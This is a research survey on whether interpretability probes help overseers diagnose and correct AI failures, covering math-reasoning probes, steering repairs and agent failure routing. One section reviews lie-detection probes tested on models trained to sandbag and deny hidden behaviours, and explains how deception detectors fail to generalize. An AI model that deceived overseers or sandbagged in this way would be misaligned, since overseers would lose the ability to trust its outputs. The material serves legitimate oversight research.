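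A failure label can lose its value in the same way. If escalation took less effort and its score rose from 0.6 to 0.8, the overseer would escalate recoverable failures too, because retrying them scores 0.78 on average. The "recoverable" label would be worthless. A label for near misses alone would still be worth 0.02, because retrying those scores 0.9.

### How accurate a label has to be

Real probes make mistakes. Suppose the original two-way label is right 80 percent of the time, for both recoverable and unrecoverable failures, and there is no rollback. Of the failures labelled "recoverable", 80 percent really are, so retrying them averages 0.8 × 0.78 = 0.624, barely more than the 0.6 from escalation. The overall score is 0.612, so the errors remove most of the perfect label's value.

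If the probe's accuracy is below 0.6 / 0.78, or about 77 percent, the overseer does better to escalate even the failures labelled "recoverable", so the label is worth nothing. Improving a probe from 55 to 75 percent could be a respectable research result, but it would not help this overseer. Improving it from 80 to 90 percent would raise the label's value from 0.012 to 0.051.

A label below the threshold is harmless only if the overseer knows to ignore it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) explains that the value of information can't be negative, because an ideal user can disregard the signal. That value is an upper bound on the benefit to anyone who uses the signal less well. An overseer who retried everything that a 70 percent accurate label marked "recoverable" would score 0.573, which is worse than having no label.

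The required accuracy also depends on how close the overseer's options are in value. When a rollback is available and the overseer already knows that a failure is recoverable, retrying and rolling back are almost equally good, at 0.78 and 0.77, so even weak evidence can change which is the better choice. A label that separates near misses from single-step failures becomes useful at about 52 percent accuracy. At 80 percent, it adds 0.044 per failure, averaged over all failures, compared with 0.012 for the equally accurate "recoverable" label. No single accuracy threshold therefore applies to every probe, and ranking probes by AUROC can put the less useful one first.

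These calculations also need reliable probabilities. In simulations, Shah and colleagues distorted the estimated probabilities enough to turn 50 percent into 73 percent. In some settings, their method then assigned value to between 23 and 51 percent of the cases where the signal was worthless. A badly calibrated probe could make a diagnosis look worth having in the same way.

### Corrections that nobody has listed

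Before the overseer could roll back, no label could have raised the score above 0.69. The increase to 0.765 required a new action. Shah and colleagues state that their results assume a fixed set of actions, and so do the calculations above. Neither includes the possible benefit that an account of the cause might suggest a correction nobody had thought of.

Suppose an investigation finds that the algebra model drops minus signs when the problem uses a long dash instead of a proper minus sign, and that this accounts for two thirds of the single-step failures. An engineer can convert the dashes before the model sees them. "Convert the dashes" wasn't on the overseer's list, and the label "single-step failure" would not have suggested it. (The label could well have suggested the rollback, which only requires the location of the faulty step.)

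A defender of the framework could reply that the list of actions should have included every possible correction from the start. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a developer is debugging a model and the available actions are all possible debugged models. That list is complete, but nobody can search it. An ideal reasoner would pick the best option immediately, while a real developer needs a way to find it, and the most practical way may be to learn the cause of the problem.

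*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) analyses this kind of search. Its decision-maker knows that there may be undiscovered actions and can explore instead of using a familiar one. Whether the decision-maker can learn to act nearly as well as possible depends on the chance of discovering something new. If that chance is too low, the decision-maker never learns to do so, and if it is somewhat higher, learning may take impractically long. The paper compares looking for the power button on a new phone, where each failed attempt leaves fewer places to look, with looking for a mathematical proof, where long failure suggests that there may be no proof to find. Causal information could make the search for a correction more like the search for the power button. Trial and error might also reach the same correction, since an engineer who cleaned up the formatting of every problem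 as a precaution would fix the dashes without learning that they mattered.

The list of states can be incomplete too. The checker might have marked a correct answer wrong, a possibility that none of the three labels covers. *The value of information and the value of awareness* (Quiggin, 2013) separates the benefit of realizing that a state is possible from the benefit of learning which state is true. In Quiggin's model the two add up to a fixed total, so the larger one is, the smaller the other. *The value of information under unawareness* (Galanis, 2015) shows that information can even have negative value for someone who is unaware of some possibilities, because they may misinterpret it. An overseer who believed that every flagged answer must be one of the three types could misinterpret a label in this way.

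Orgad and colleagues propose criteria that apply to new corrections as well as familiar ones. They call interpretability work actionable if it produces insights about a model that "inform or guide actions toward non-interpretability objectives", such as better performance or safety. An insight can be a finding about how a model represents its inputs, an explanation of a mechanism, or a method that clarifies the model's behaviour. The actions must be decisions that people would not have made otherwise, a requirement close to Shah and colleagues' condition.

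Actionability has two dimensions in their account, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the action is specified. A companion post, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), contrasts a vague remark that a finding "could inform safety research" with an exact implementation in code. Validation is the evidence that the action works. "The model has trouble with punctuation" would be low on both dimensions. "Replace long dashes with minus signs" is concrete, but unvalidated until somebody has made the replacement on a few hundred problems and counted the errors. A concrete proposal adds a row to the table, and validation supplies the numbers in that row.

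Hullman objects that these criteria are too loose to show whether a method has worked. If researchers don't specify the states, the prior probabilities and the scoring, they can't tell whether a poor result comes from a bad explanation, an unsuitable task or participants who were aiming for a different score. Hullman suggests a more practical test could define the state as the result of an intervention, such as whether a fix based on sparse autoencoder features reduces a model's toxicity on new cases. This is a good way to evaluate a fix, but someone has to come up with the fix first.

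The value of the dash correction depends on what else the overseer can do. The correction prevents 20 percent of the original failures, and each of those now scores 1. For an overseer who has no label and escalates everything else, the average score per original failure rises from 0.60 to 0.68. For an overseer who already has a perfect three-way label and a rollback, it rises from 0.765 to 0.775, because the rollback was already repairing most of these errors. If the investigation used resources worth 40 correct answers, the correction would make up for them after 500 original failures in the first case and 4,000 in the second.

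## Tests of whether probes can tell kinds of failure apart

The mathematics example assumed labels of known accuracy. Subhnil and colleagues tested how well probes can supply such labels. They ran two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3 4B and 8B (4 and 8 billion parameters), on 35,854 hard mathematics problems, usually four times each, and trained several probes on the models' activations (also called hidden states).

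### Three kinds of wrong answer

The researchers cut each wrong solution into steps of at least 400 tokens to sort the solutions by type of failure. They had the model continue eight times (16 at some points) from the bare problem, from each of the first two steps, and from every second step after that. A solution is a capability gap if its estimated chance of success never exceeds 0.1, a near miss if the chance is still above 0.1 at the end, and a single-step failure if the chance drops to 0.1 or below partway through and stays there. The threshold is just above one in 16, so one lucky continuation out of 16 doesn't make a solution count as recoverable.

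Of the 8B model's 24,871 wrong solutions, about 53 percent were capability gaps, 38 percent single-step failures and 9 percent near misses. The share of capability gaps may be too high because each continuation stopped at 4,096 tokens, whereas the original attempts could run to about 16,000. The model might have solved some of these problems with a higher limit.

The researchers trained their main probe, the confidence probe, only on whether each final answer was right. It separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.81 and was well calibrated overall. They counted a wrong answer as missed if the probe gave it a 0.5 or higher chance of being correct. On the 8B model, the probe missed 81 percent of single-step failures, 80 percent of capability gaps and 47 percent of near misses. The probe could miss this many failures and still be well calibrated overall because only 17 percent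 of all the solutions were wrong.

The probe is therefore best at catching near misses, which are the rarest failures and the easiest to fix with another attempt. They make up about a fifth of the wrong answers it flags, more than twice their share of all wrong answers. The probe misses most capability gaps, which an overseer would want to escalate. It also misses single-step failures more often than near misses, which harder problems or longer solutions might explain. The researchers adjusted for both, and for the position of the answer and the chance of success from the start. After these adjustments, the probe was still 12.5 percentage points more likely to miss a single-step failure than a near miss at 8B. At 4B the difference was only 3.7 points, below the 8-point minimum they had set in advance.

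A probe's score has no fixed meaning as a sign of the failure type, even when the overseer already knows that the answer is wrong. On the 8B model, the confidence probe scored a random single-step failure above a random near miss with probability 0.76, so a high score would point to a single-step failure. A second probe, reading the same hidden states, did so with probability only 0.40, so a high score would point to a near miss. The second probe was trained on the success rates of continuations. A near miss by definition still has successful continuations at the end, and Subhnil and colleagues think this is why the second probe ranked near misses higher. They can't be sure, because the two probes also differed in which steps they could read together, how they weighted the steps and how long they were trained. To infer the failure type from a score, the overseer has to know how the probe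 was trained, and even then the type describes only the prospects of recovery, not the cause of the failure.

The researchers also trained a classifier on the failure types. It uses the transcoder features of one finished wrong solution to predict whether the problem is a capability gap or a source of single-step failures. At 8B its AUROC was 0.721, compared with 0.666 for the best of twelve baselines that used information other than hidden states, such as the problem's wording and the solutions' length. The difference of 0.055 just exceeds the 0.05 margin the researchers had set beforehand, while the 4B difference of 0.049 just falls short. The same classifier on ordinary hidden states reached only 0.646 at 8B, less than the best baseline. The transcoder's advantage may come from what its features represent or from supplying 40 times as many numbers. The researchers didn't test a random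 encoding of the same size, which would have helped separate these explanations.

An AUROC of 0.721 is modest for choosing a correction. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, a cutoff with equal error rates would classify about 66 percent of cases correctly, but the overseer in the worked example needed about 77 percent. A stricter cutoff could still pick out a few cases worth retrying.

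### Finding the faulty step

A rollback requires only the location of the error, so a probe that found the faulty step would be useful even if it couldn't name the type of failure. In single-step failures, this step tends to come late, about three quarters of the way through the solution at the 8B scale. Subhnil and colleagues therefore compared their probes with a rule that uses only the solution's length and always picks the step at the same fraction of the way through.

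No single probe beat the rule. On the 4B model, a probe trained to point to the faulty step came within two steps of it in 46.3 percent of cases, against 46.9 percent for the rule, and it didn't beat the rule in any of ten runs. On the 8B model, the only design tested scored 42.9 percent against the rule's 50.3. Averaging five of the 4B probes beat the rule by 2.6 points under one of two training settings, so the hidden states probably contain some information about where the faulty step is that length alone doesn't provide.

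Faults in the data may have hidden some of the probes' ability to tell failures apart. The reference locations come from as few as four continuations per point, and a second set of continuations put 84 of 815 single-step failures into a different category. In about half the solutions, the hidden state recorded for the final step came from an earlier one. The results cover only one model family, at two sizes, on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They are good evidence against assuming that an ordinary correctness probe can sort failures by kind, but a better probe might do so, and failures in other kinds of work might be easier or harder to sort.

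### Information a model encodes and information it uses

Even a probe that sorted failures perfectly would show only that the activations encode the failure type, meaning that a classifier can recover it from them. The model uses that information only if changing it would change what the model does. Researchers who studied grammar in earlier language models developed separate tests for encoding and for use.

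Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe's accuracy reflects the activations or the probe's own capacity to learn. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained the same probes to predict random tags, assigned once to each word in the vocabulary, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorizing which tag goes with which word. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on real parts of speech and 71.2 percent on random tags, while a small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. The difference between the two scores, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The network's accuracy on parts of speech, though slightly higher, was therefore much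 weaker evidence about ELMo.

Other researchers agreed that a comparison is needed but objected to the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same tag in the control task, which makes the task an unnatural memorization exercise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether random tags are absent from the activations. A probe that looked highly selective by another test scored 74.5 percent on the random tags, so the control task would have made it look the least selective. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, so a probe scores worse if it needs a lot of data or parameters.

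Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to the problem. On reasoning traces, a probe can score well just by detecting how far along the trace a state is, which is also why Subhnil and colleagues needed their length rule. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies probes that predict whether copying a hidden state from a chain of reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on them. These controls could exploit position but nothing else about a state. All 50 main probes outperformed their controls, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

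A probe can be perfectly selective and still find information that the model doesn't use. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for this in *Amnesic Probing* by deleting information from BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on from the activations, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could find the property. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

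Removing part-of-speech information reduced BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94.1 to 61.9 percent, while removing random directions reduced it only to 89.7 percent, so BERT was evidently using something the procedure had deleted. Probes could also detect where a phrase begins with 85 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for always guessing the more common answer. But deleting that information left word-prediction accuracy essentially unchanged, at 94.2 percent. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from deletion, though six is a small sample and the result applies to one stage of the network. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used the phrase boundaries at an earlier layer.

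More recent work also finds that what can be decoded from a model's activations can differ from what drives its output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks activations into sparse autoencoder features and ranks them by their weight in a probe and by how sensitive the model's output is to them. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped the output far more often than deleting features that ranked high only by probe weight. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports that language models can encode which of two events causes the other while their yes-or-no answers fail to express it. Conversely, Subhnil and colleagues cite work by Nadaf (2026) in which some directions steered a model's output although three decoding methods, including a probe, had failed to find the answer there.

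High probe accuracy and a large intervention effect sometimes occur at the same layer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) examines Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images. A probe with access to the whole hidden state distinguished the tasks perfectly at every layer, so its accuracy could not show where the important computation took place. A probe restricted to one direction did well only in roughly the first half of the network. It was perfect at layer 5, where intervening along that direction also had its largest effect. The restricted probe's accuracy narrowed the search to 16 layers, but identifying the right one required the intervention.

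An overseer who only wants to stop bad answers can rely on information encoded in the model, even without evidence that the model uses it. The overseer needs that evidence if the correction is supposed to work by changing what the probe reads.

### What hidden states add to simpler signals

A probe may also give an overseer no new information. The text of an answer, and the probability the model assigned to each word of it, often show that something is wrong. Subhnil and colleagues' confidence probe had an AUROC of 0.81 at 8B parameters, but a classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.77. Adding the probe to the text features raised the AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041 across the models and training methods.

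Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, used a more demanding comparison. They combined the question, the answer, the word probabilities and the agreement among repeated answers into one baseline, then added a probe's score. In one task, the models had to give the catalogue number of a cybersecurity weakness or attack technique, and the error to detect was an invented number. Adding the probe improved AUROC by about 0.004. In the other task, which was multiple choice, it improved AUROC by 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B once the baseline included the full response. The probe alone did better on the catalogue numbers, even though it added less there. A classifier given only the number already had an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen2.5-7B, so there was little left to add.

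*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) found that probes had no consistent advantage over the model's own confidence in telling working code from broken code. It compared attempts at the same programming problem, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognizing hard problems. On DiffuCoder-7B, the probe's AUROC was 0.842, against 0.838 for a measure of the model's certainty about each word, although this comparison rests on only 95 attempts. On Qwen2.5-Coder, the probe scored 0.677 and the model's confidence 0.703. The probe could also distinguish working programs from broken ones that differed by a small edit, such as "<" changed to "<=", with an AUROC of about 0.67, so it was not just responding to style.

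These comparisons measure how much information a probe adds, but an overseer also has to consider how much compute it takes to get that information. Li and colleagues' baseline requires the model to answer each question several times, so a probe that performed as well from a single run would be worth having even if it added nothing to the full baseline. That argument is weaker against baselines that take little compute, such as Subhnil and colleagues' text features, which need only the finished solution.

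### What deception probes generalize to

Labels are clear in mathematics and code, because one can check whether an answer is right or a program passes its tests. For deception, researchers disagree about both what a probe should detect and how well probes detect it. A common training method is to instruct a model to be honest or to deceive, then train a probe to tell the two cases apart. This leaves open whether the probe also detects lies the model tells without being instructed to.

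In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared lie detection in two settings. In the first, prompts told or pressured models to lie about facts they knew. Detection improved with model capability across 31 models, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. For the second, they trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour, such as deliberately doing badly at mathematics questions in English, and to deny it when asked.

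The probes did much worse on the trained lies. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, is 0.5 at chance. It fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for a probe design by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for Cooney and colleagues' own design, which asks the model "did you lie?" and reads the activations at its answer. Both probes had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies, so they ranked the answers equally well and differed in balanced accuracy because of their thresholds. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had earlier reported catching at least 96 percent of lies at a 1 percent false positive rate, but Cooney and colleagues found an error in the released code for calibrating the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2 percent.

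Training was probably not the only reason for the decline. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe design was still near chance when prompts alone made the model conceal its knowledge of the user's gender, one of the hidden behaviours. It apparently doesn't detect this kind of lie, whether training or prompting produces it. The "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 on the prompted version, so training seems a likelier explanation for its decline.

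That probe's results also show how much a ranking of detectors depends on the test. It was the best of the probes on trained lies but among those that scored worse than chance with von Klinski and colleagues' shared role-play prompt. A model playing a flat-earther might well call "the Earth is round" a lie, and the probe's output may have reflected the character's view.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested for other things that probes might mistake for honesty. In one test, examples scored by a rule that rewards wrong answers make a false answer more likely than the true one. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe design had an AUROC of 0.399 on this test, which is below chance, so it tended to rate the likelier falsehood as more truthful. Another test uses a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, with no instruction to state it. Some probes made every comparison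 correctly, and one got them all backwards. Each of the eight earlier probe types failed at least one of the three tests of this kind.

The critics' results give some grounds for optimism, because a probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained to separate truth from obedience also passed these tests. If poor training data caused many of the failures, better data may fix them. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) changes the probe's input instead. It has a model adopt various personas, finds the main directions in which the activations differ between them, and trains probes only on those directions. These probes transferred to new datasets better than probes trained on the raw activations.

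Natarajan and colleagues respond to the same problem by recommending a probe for each specific threat instead of a universal detector. They found that the choice of training instructions accounted for 70.6 percent of the variation in probe performance. Their approach suits an overseer watching for one known kind of deception, but it is less useful for identifying which kind has occurred, because the larger gains they report depend on already knowing the type. Results can also vary a lot between types. At a 2 percent false positive rate, Zhang and colleagues' probe for false claims caught more than half of its targets, but a combined detector that also covered concealment and equivocation caught only 35.9 percent.

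### Why intent is hard to label

All of these scores assume that the test labels are right. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody yet has the examples needed to evaluate a detector of strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. They contrast a poker player who bluffs with a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. The player acts on a view of what the opponent will believe, whereas the dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. One test is whether the behaviour changes when the target is plainly sceptical. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice looks more like the dog, so a probe that detects its wrong answers might miss strategic deception.

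A test can also label a response deceptive when the model is open about what it is doing. In an early version of one test, a user says that the correct answer to a biology question will help make a bioweapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often picked a wrong letter, which the test would count as deception, but then told the user that the answer was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the plan.

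One way to avoid judging a model's intent is to define a lie by what the model says elsewhere. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses examples from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies. Under the benchmark's main rule, a reply is a lie if somebody instructed the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise gets right. This rule is easy to apply, but it assumes that the model's belief stays the same when the prompt changes, which may not always be true. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they had great difficulty getting it to drop the claim. They did not have this difficulty when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. They conclude that the first prompt had probably changed what the model believed about itself, in which case its false statements were sincere.

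Cooney and colleagues tried to meet this objection by checking beliefs directly. They kept only examples where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief, then tested whether the belief affected other tasks. For example, a model that secretly took the user to be a woman should use feminine endings when translating the user's words into French. On such tasks, their models based on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the intended gender 78 percent of the time. This is better evidence of a belief than a trained denial alone. But the researchers acknowledge that establishing what a model believes is itself a form of lie detection, so their tests can include only lies that some method already detects. Selecting examples by their written reasoning also favours detectors that read that reasoning. A language model that did so reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies.

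How much this matters depends on how the probe is used. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that lie detectors will be one of several useful tools in an audit, from a "strong hope", that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. A probe can be useful in an audit even if it responds to general misbehaviour rather than to lying. They judge the strong hope to be well out of reach. Smith and colleagues accept that probes trained on simple lies might generalize to strategic ones, but they want evidence of this before anyone pauses a deployment because of a probe's output.

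*No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* argues that developers can put off understanding a model when they build a probe, but need that understanding later to check what the probe detects. The essay makes an exception for tasks like spotting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), where people can judge the result from the text. In the case of the refund agent, payment records would show whether its message was false, so a company could validate a probe for false messages without settling what the agent intended. Validating a probe for intent would require a test more like the one for the dog, such as checking whether the agent stops claiming success when the customer can see the account balance.

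## Tests of whether a diagnosis leads to a working correction

A probe can correctly identify a failure that nobody knows how to fix. Researchers have tested corrections by applying them automatically, without a human overseer, and counting the failures they fix and the correct outputs they break.

Suppose that a share a of a model's outputs is already right, and that a correction repairs a share r of the wrong outputs and breaks a share b of the right ones. Accuracy then changes by

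(1 − a)r − ab.

If a model is right 90 percent of the time, a correction that repairs half of its errors and breaks 5 percent of its right answers adds only half a percentage point to its accuracy. If a probe flags 80 percent of the errors and 10 percent of the right answers, and the overseer corrects only the flagged answers, the gain rises to about 3.6 points. A label that gives no information about how to repair an error can therefore still help by limiting where the overseer applies a correction, but only if some correction works.

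### Steering with what a probe finds

An early result suggested that finding where a model stores something may not show where to change it. Researchers had used causal tracing to find where language models store facts. They scrambled the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", restored the original activations one layer at a time, and noted which layers brought back the right answer. They then changed the fact by editing weights in those layers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tested whether the tracing results predicted where an edit would work best, and found almost no relationship. Edits could succeed in layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact.

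Later tests have often used steering instead of editing weights, and their results disagree. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that steering along the directions found by hallucination probes, which detect made-up claims, corrected none of the hallucinations in models of several architectures and sizes. The paper interprets the directions as correlates of the process that produces a hallucination, not as its mechanism. It concludes that a system with such a probe also needs a response other than steering when the probe flags an answer, such as withholding the answer or looking up the facts.

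*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways to correct a model's errors on a medical task. Physicians had judged 144 of the 400 short cases to contain a hazard, such as a drug interaction or a risk of suicide. Qwen 2.5 7B caught 65 of the hazards, or 45 percent, but a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

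The researchers then tried to make the model act on this information. They trained a sparse autoencoder, picked the 20 features most associated with hazards, and set each to its average level in the hazards the model had caught. In a separate test, they steered the model at several strengths along the difference between its average activations for caught and missed hazards, at the layer where the probe did best. They also used a similar method, activation patching, one layer earlier. In a different model, Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, they changed the levels of the concepts most associated with hazards.

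| Intervention | Missed hazards repaired | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts switched off (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts switched off (Steerling) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Autoencoder features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 5 (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering, strength 1 (Qwen) | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 1 (Qwen) | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
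| Steering, strength 10 (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Concept steering broke more detections than it repaired and did no better than changing random concepts. Switching the hazard concepts off repaired more misses than turning them up, which suggests the repairs came from disturbing the model rather than from what the concepts represent. Strong steering did better, raising the number of hazards caught from 65 to 80. The direction probably mattered, because at strength 5 steering gained a net 10 cases, while a random direction repaired 3 and broke 9. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at strength 10.

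Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between Qwen's knowledge and its behavior. This is probably an overestimate, because the figure subtracts a detection rate from an AUROC, and the two measure different things. The probe's task may also have been easy, since a physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real patient messages. A classifier that recognized only where a case came from would have an AUROC of 0.83. The probe already reached 0.96 at the earliest layer, so much of its success may have come from the wording of the cases rather than medical judgement by the model.

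The model's own score may also be too low. The researchers searched its replies for phrases such as "call your doctor" and so overlooked advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider. A refined search raised the detection rate to 73 percent. About half of the 79 recorded misses were therefore probably detections, and some of the repairs may have changed only the wording of a reply.

The failed repairs may not reflect a general limit on steering. Basu and colleagues trained the autoencoder on about 63,000 tokens from the same 400 cases, and on average 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active at once, far too many to interpret easily. They suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but setting 20 features may have been too small a change to matter. Both models are small by current standards. The study did not try retraining, which the researchers think might succeed where steering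 failed. They also propose using the probe without steering, to send likely misses to a person.

The successful repairs could look better than they were because the counts cover only hazardous cases, and steering a model towards raising an alarm could also produce false alarms in benign ones. Despite these reservations, the study is good evidence that a probe's AUROC doesn't predict how many errors an intervention on the same activations will repair.

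### Repairs that use the probe's own answer

A probe that flags an error usually doesn't show what the output should have been. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) designed a task in which the probe can supply the answer. Each prompt pairs several nouns with action words, adds filler text, and asks which action belongs to one of the nouns. Models often gave the wrong action, but a probe could sometimes recover the right one from their activations. Whenever the probe's answer differed from the model's, the researchers steered the activations away from the model's answer and towards the probe's.

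Steering raised accuracy on all eight models tested, by an average of 16.8 points. The largest gain was on Pythia-1.4B, where accuracy rose from 32.3 to 75.2 percent. Steering corrected 67 percent of that model's errors and made 7 percent of its correct answers wrong, while a random direction of the same size corrected only 8 percent of the errors.

The researchers also steered towards the true answer, to see what a perfect probe would have achieved. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, steering towards the probe's answer repaired 31 percent of errors and broke 36 percent of correct answers. Steering towards the true answer repaired 94 percent of errors, so a better diagnosis would have made a large difference for this model. On DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, steering towards the true answer repaired only 18 percent of errors, so even a perfect diagnosis would have achieved little with this correction.

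Inserting the probe's answer into the prompt before the question helped DeepSeek-Coder much more than steering did. It raised accuracy by 40.7 points in a version of the task with more pairs and less filler, while steering raised it by 4 points in the original version. How much a diagnosis helps can therefore depend heavily on how the overseer applies it.

Ravulapalli and colleagues note several differences from the studies in which steering failed. They gave each case its own target instead of using one direction for all cases, and they chose the layer on separate data. They don't claim their method would have worked on the medical task. Their own task is artificial, with one-word answers, and when they fixed the layer in advance for four other small models, steering repaired at most 19 percent of errors. An overseer who trusted the probe could also use its answer directly instead of steering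 the model, so the steering results are most useful as evidence that the activations the probe reads can affect the output.

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, used a probe to trigger repairs without supplying the answer. They gave small models arithmetic problems with an error planted in an earlier step. The probe detected the planted errors with an AUROC above 0.98, but it was no better than chance at predicting which of them would turn a right final answer into a wrong one (AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53).

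When the probe fired, the researchers tried one of three repairs:

- They reminded the model to recheck its work.
- They had the model write the previous step again.
- They sampled four versions of the next step and kept the one that the probe scored as least like an error.

On 65 problems with Qwen2.5-3B, the reminder changed no outcomes. Rewriting the previous step repaired 21 answers and broke 16, and sampling repaired 4 and broke 1. Rewriting reduced how often the probe fired from nearly all of the problems to 32 to 39 percent of them, but accuracy improved little. The planted error was evidently not the main cause of most wrong answers, since the standard models answered fewer than a third of the problems correctly even without one.

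The results also varied by the kind of error. Rewriting repaired 7 answers and broke 1 when the planted step had the wrong unit, but it repaired 2 and broke 4 when the step took a percentage of the wrong base. Picking the best repair for each kind of error with hindsight would have raised the net gain from 5 answers to 10, the most that a perfect label for the kind of error could have achieved here. However, the groups had only 9 to 16 problems each. Goel and colleagues suggest choosing repairs this way but have not yet built a probe that identifies the kind of error.

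### Choosing a correction from a failure label

Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, tested this idea on a much larger scale. They ran AI agents on nine benchmarks, including factual questions, spreadsheet work and written procedures, and then reran the same tasks with one part of the setup changed. They labelled the failures from logs and simple rules about the answers, and assigned a correction to each label before looking at any of the reruns:

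- *Procedural failures*, where the agent broke a rule or skipped a required step, called for a "skill", a set of written instructions.
- *Execution failures*, such as a broken tool call, called for a scaffold that shows the agent its errors and allows up to three retries. This group also included answers in the wrong format and actions on the wrong item.
- *Capability failures*, such as missing knowledge, called for a stronger model.

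The main comparison covers 748 failures by Qwen3.5-9B. The table gives the percentage of failures that became successes after each change, with the assigned correction in bold.

| Label | Failures | Plain rerun | Written instructions | Error feedback | Larger budget | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 53 | 9.4 | **20.8** | 9.4 | 3.8 | 37.7 |
| Execution | 428 | 4.3 | 18.4 | **33.5** | 5.2 | 48.2 |
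| Capability | 267 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 | **65.5** |

Jin and colleagues compared each assigned correction with the average of the other three, leaving out the plain rerun. The assigned correction scored 9.58 points higher for execution failures and 64.54 points higher for capability failures. For procedural failures the difference was 3.77 points, with a 95 percent interval from −5.66 to 14.47, so the assigned correction may have had no advantage.

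The labels would help an overseer choose a correction less than these differences suggest. The stronger model repaired the most failures of every kind, so an overseer who could freely switch to it would do so regardless of the label. The labels are more useful to someone who has to keep the same model. Without a switch, instructions worked best on procedural failures and error feedback worked best on execution failures, while nothing helped much with capability failures. Knowing that a failure belonged to the last group would at least prevent some pointless retries.

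Knowing the benchmark might also have been nearly as useful as knowing the label. All the capability failures in the comparison came from one set of factual questions, and all the procedural failures came from one set of written procedures. Two benchmarks contained a mixture of labels, so the researchers could test whether the label helps predict which corrections will work once the benchmark and the model are known. Adding the label improved some measures of prediction but did not clearly improve the AUROC. The researchers could label only 56.5 percent of failures, and error feedback repaired the unlabelled failures less often.

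In 59.7 percent of the study's comparisons, no single change that the researchers tested corrected the failure.

Jin and colleagues also tested a router that chose corrections based on the predicted type of failure. It reached an average score of 40.1 percent, compared with 45.3 percent when every task received the same instructions and error feedback. An idealized router that saw the outcome of one run before choosing for the others reached 49.2 percent, so better choices could have helped, but the predicted labels were not good enough.

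A small trial worked better than the router. The researchers ran Qwen with error feedback and a stronger model on 20 tasks with known answers from each benchmark, then switched to the stronger model only on the benchmarks where it scored higher. This gave an average score of 57.4, compared with 53.5 for always using the stronger model, and cost 36 percent less. The result supports the defenders of trials described earlier, because the method needs no diagnosis. It does need tasks with known answers, and a benchmark's later tasks have to resemble the ones in the trial.

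The same study shows how much counting only repairs can overstate the benefit of a correction. Over 85,392 pairs of runs, adding error feedback turned 3,886 failures into successes and 2,340 successes into failures, so the number of repairs was about two and a half times the net gain. Some of the changes in both directions must be due to chance, since an agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next with nothing changed.

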